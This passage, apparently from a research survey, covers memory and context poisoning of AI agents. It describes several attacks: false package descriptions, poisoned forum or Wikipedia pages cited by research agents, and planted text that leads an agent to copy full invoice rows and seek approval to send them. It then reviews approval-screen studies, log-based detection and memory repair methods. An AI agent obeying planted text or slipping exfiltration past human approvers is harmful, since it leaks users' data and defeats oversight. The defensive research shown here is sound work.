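The simpler defence of showing a language model the source and letting it judge did little. When Louck and colleagues rewrote each description as a statement by its publisher, the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases. Adding a warning that nobody had verified these statements reduced the successful attacks to 51, but also changed 9.3% of honest choices. The strongest label, placed around the false sentence itself, left three successful attacks. In one reply, the agent mistook the label for a warning from the registry about the honest package.

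Warning people about attempts to persuade them has had mixed results. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 55.5% of participants chose sponsored books when they saw "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive in conversations about policy.

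Citations help only if people check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 42.1% of the 197 participants who received citations checked at least one. Those who checked trusted the answers less, perhaps because sceptical people are more likely to check. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found no evidence that people noticed invalid references, even when they spent more time on an answer. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred to see the exact passage behind a claim, but this does not show that seeing it would help them judge the claim better.

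An agent can also correctly cite a poisoned page. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), agents that write cited reports often rely on the same few forum threads and Wikipedia entries. An attacker who edits one of those pages can influence the answers to many different questions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that poisoned context can influence approvals. In one of its scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from supplier invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless unless the approver knows what the file contains.

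Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four approval screens.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
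| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Trusted software supplied these facts from its own records, so poisoned text could not rewrite the summary through the model. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganising that information is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. In daily use, far fewer than half of requests would be unsafe, and people might pay less attention.

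People who are not expecting an attack seem rarely to notice one. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with compromised agents. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly.

None of these experiments measured whether people reject a poisoned memory when they can see its origin. Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's memories and remove any they do not remember creating. This advice may be hard to follow, because most genuine memories could look unfamiliar too. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that only 84 of 2,050 ChatGPT memories (4%) came from an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that".

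### What retrieval logs can show

After a harmful answer or action, an investigator needs to know what the agent stored, what it later read and what it did next. In a June article on guarding AI memory, Microsoft (2026) says that Copilot's audit logs record when a memory changes. It also describes a goal of tracing a memory from its source to its influence on later conversations.

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, notes that if an agent can get the attacker's text only by calling a memory tool, that call must appear in the tool-call log before the harmful action. It did in all 289 successful attacks in the relevant tests, which involved sending emails or sharing documents. If the software instead adds memories to the context automatically, as HERMES does, the same attack can succeed without a logged memory call.

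One experiment kept the attacker's text in the context and varied only whether memory also contained it. The agent retrieved the text in all 108 trials in which memory contained it and in none of the 108 in which it did not. Leong therefore withdrew an earlier claim that agents skip a memory lookup when they already have the text. Even if a log shows that the agent never retrieved the false account number, the number may still have been in the context.

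Leong also tried to detect attacks by looking for the sequence "read memory, then send". This failed because agents doing legitimate work follow the same sequence, and the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions in tests with 13 models. If 100 of 10,000 sessions were attacks and the detector caught them all, the lower rate would still add about 2,445 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of alerts would be real. A check for recipients outside the organisation flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails in one test, and combining the two checks still flagged 45%. The latest version of the paper withdraws an earlier recommendation to use the sequence as a first filter.

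Also logging the software's own retrievals would show which memories it loaded automatically, and standard monitoring formats already support this. Such a log could show that the March note was in the context when the assistant proposed the payment, but not whether the note was false or caused the proposal.

### Tracing and undoing the damage

An investigator can test whether a suspected memory caused an output by replaying the task without it and checking whether the output changes. *Visual Inception* (2026) does this for one memory at a time. *MemAudit* (2026) starts from harmful outputs and looks for a set of memories whose removal would make the harm less likely.

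Testing one memory at a time can miss copies. If two notes both contain the false account number and either is enough to cause the payment, removing only one changes nothing, so each looks harmless. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, $\Delta_i = \Delta_j = 0$. Removing both does change the result, which makes their interaction score $\Omega_{ij}$ negative.

An investigator who finds the original poisoned entry also has to deal with anything derived from it, such as the later poisoned entries in MemoryDojo. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore treats all the derived items an investigator can find, including summaries, cached plans and skills, as the unit of recovery.

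Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) built *MEMOREPAIR*, a repair system based on this principle. It withdraws everything derived from the bad entry, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and restores only items that pass a check. Without such repair, agents were still exposed to invalid memories at rates of 69.8% to 94.3%. The system reduced this to 0%, but only with a complete record of what had influenced each memory. The printing firm's assistant would not have that record if it had saved the March note without its source.

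Not every derived memory is wrong, however. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found that, when memories had become outdated, an agent could stay almost as accurate as with ideal repair while rebuilding 44–57% fewer of them. Skipping rebuilds is riskier after an attack, because a planted claim may have affected a summary in ways that are hard to see.

Some memory entries mix true and planted content. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports that no automatic method could remove a planted instruction from such an entry without destroying the true information. It recommends setting these entries aside for human review. For planted facts in general, recording where entries came from and restoring an earlier state worked far better than scanning the content, which did little better than doing nothing.

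Deleting poisoned memories may not correct the agent's work. In one case from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), three memories contained the same wrong name for a button on a web page. Other repair methods deleted those memories, but the agent still gave the wrong answer. The paper's method also replayed the affected steps, and the agent then answered correctly.

Restoring a pre-attack copy of the memory is simpler, but it loses everything the agent has learned since. The June 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to restore an earlier state, and none reported how well recovery worked after corruption or what resources it required. If the printing firm restored its memory from before the March email, the assistant would lose six weeks of genuine notes, and the fraudster would still have the money. The assistant might also pay other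 invoices again unless the payment software kept its own record of completed transfers.
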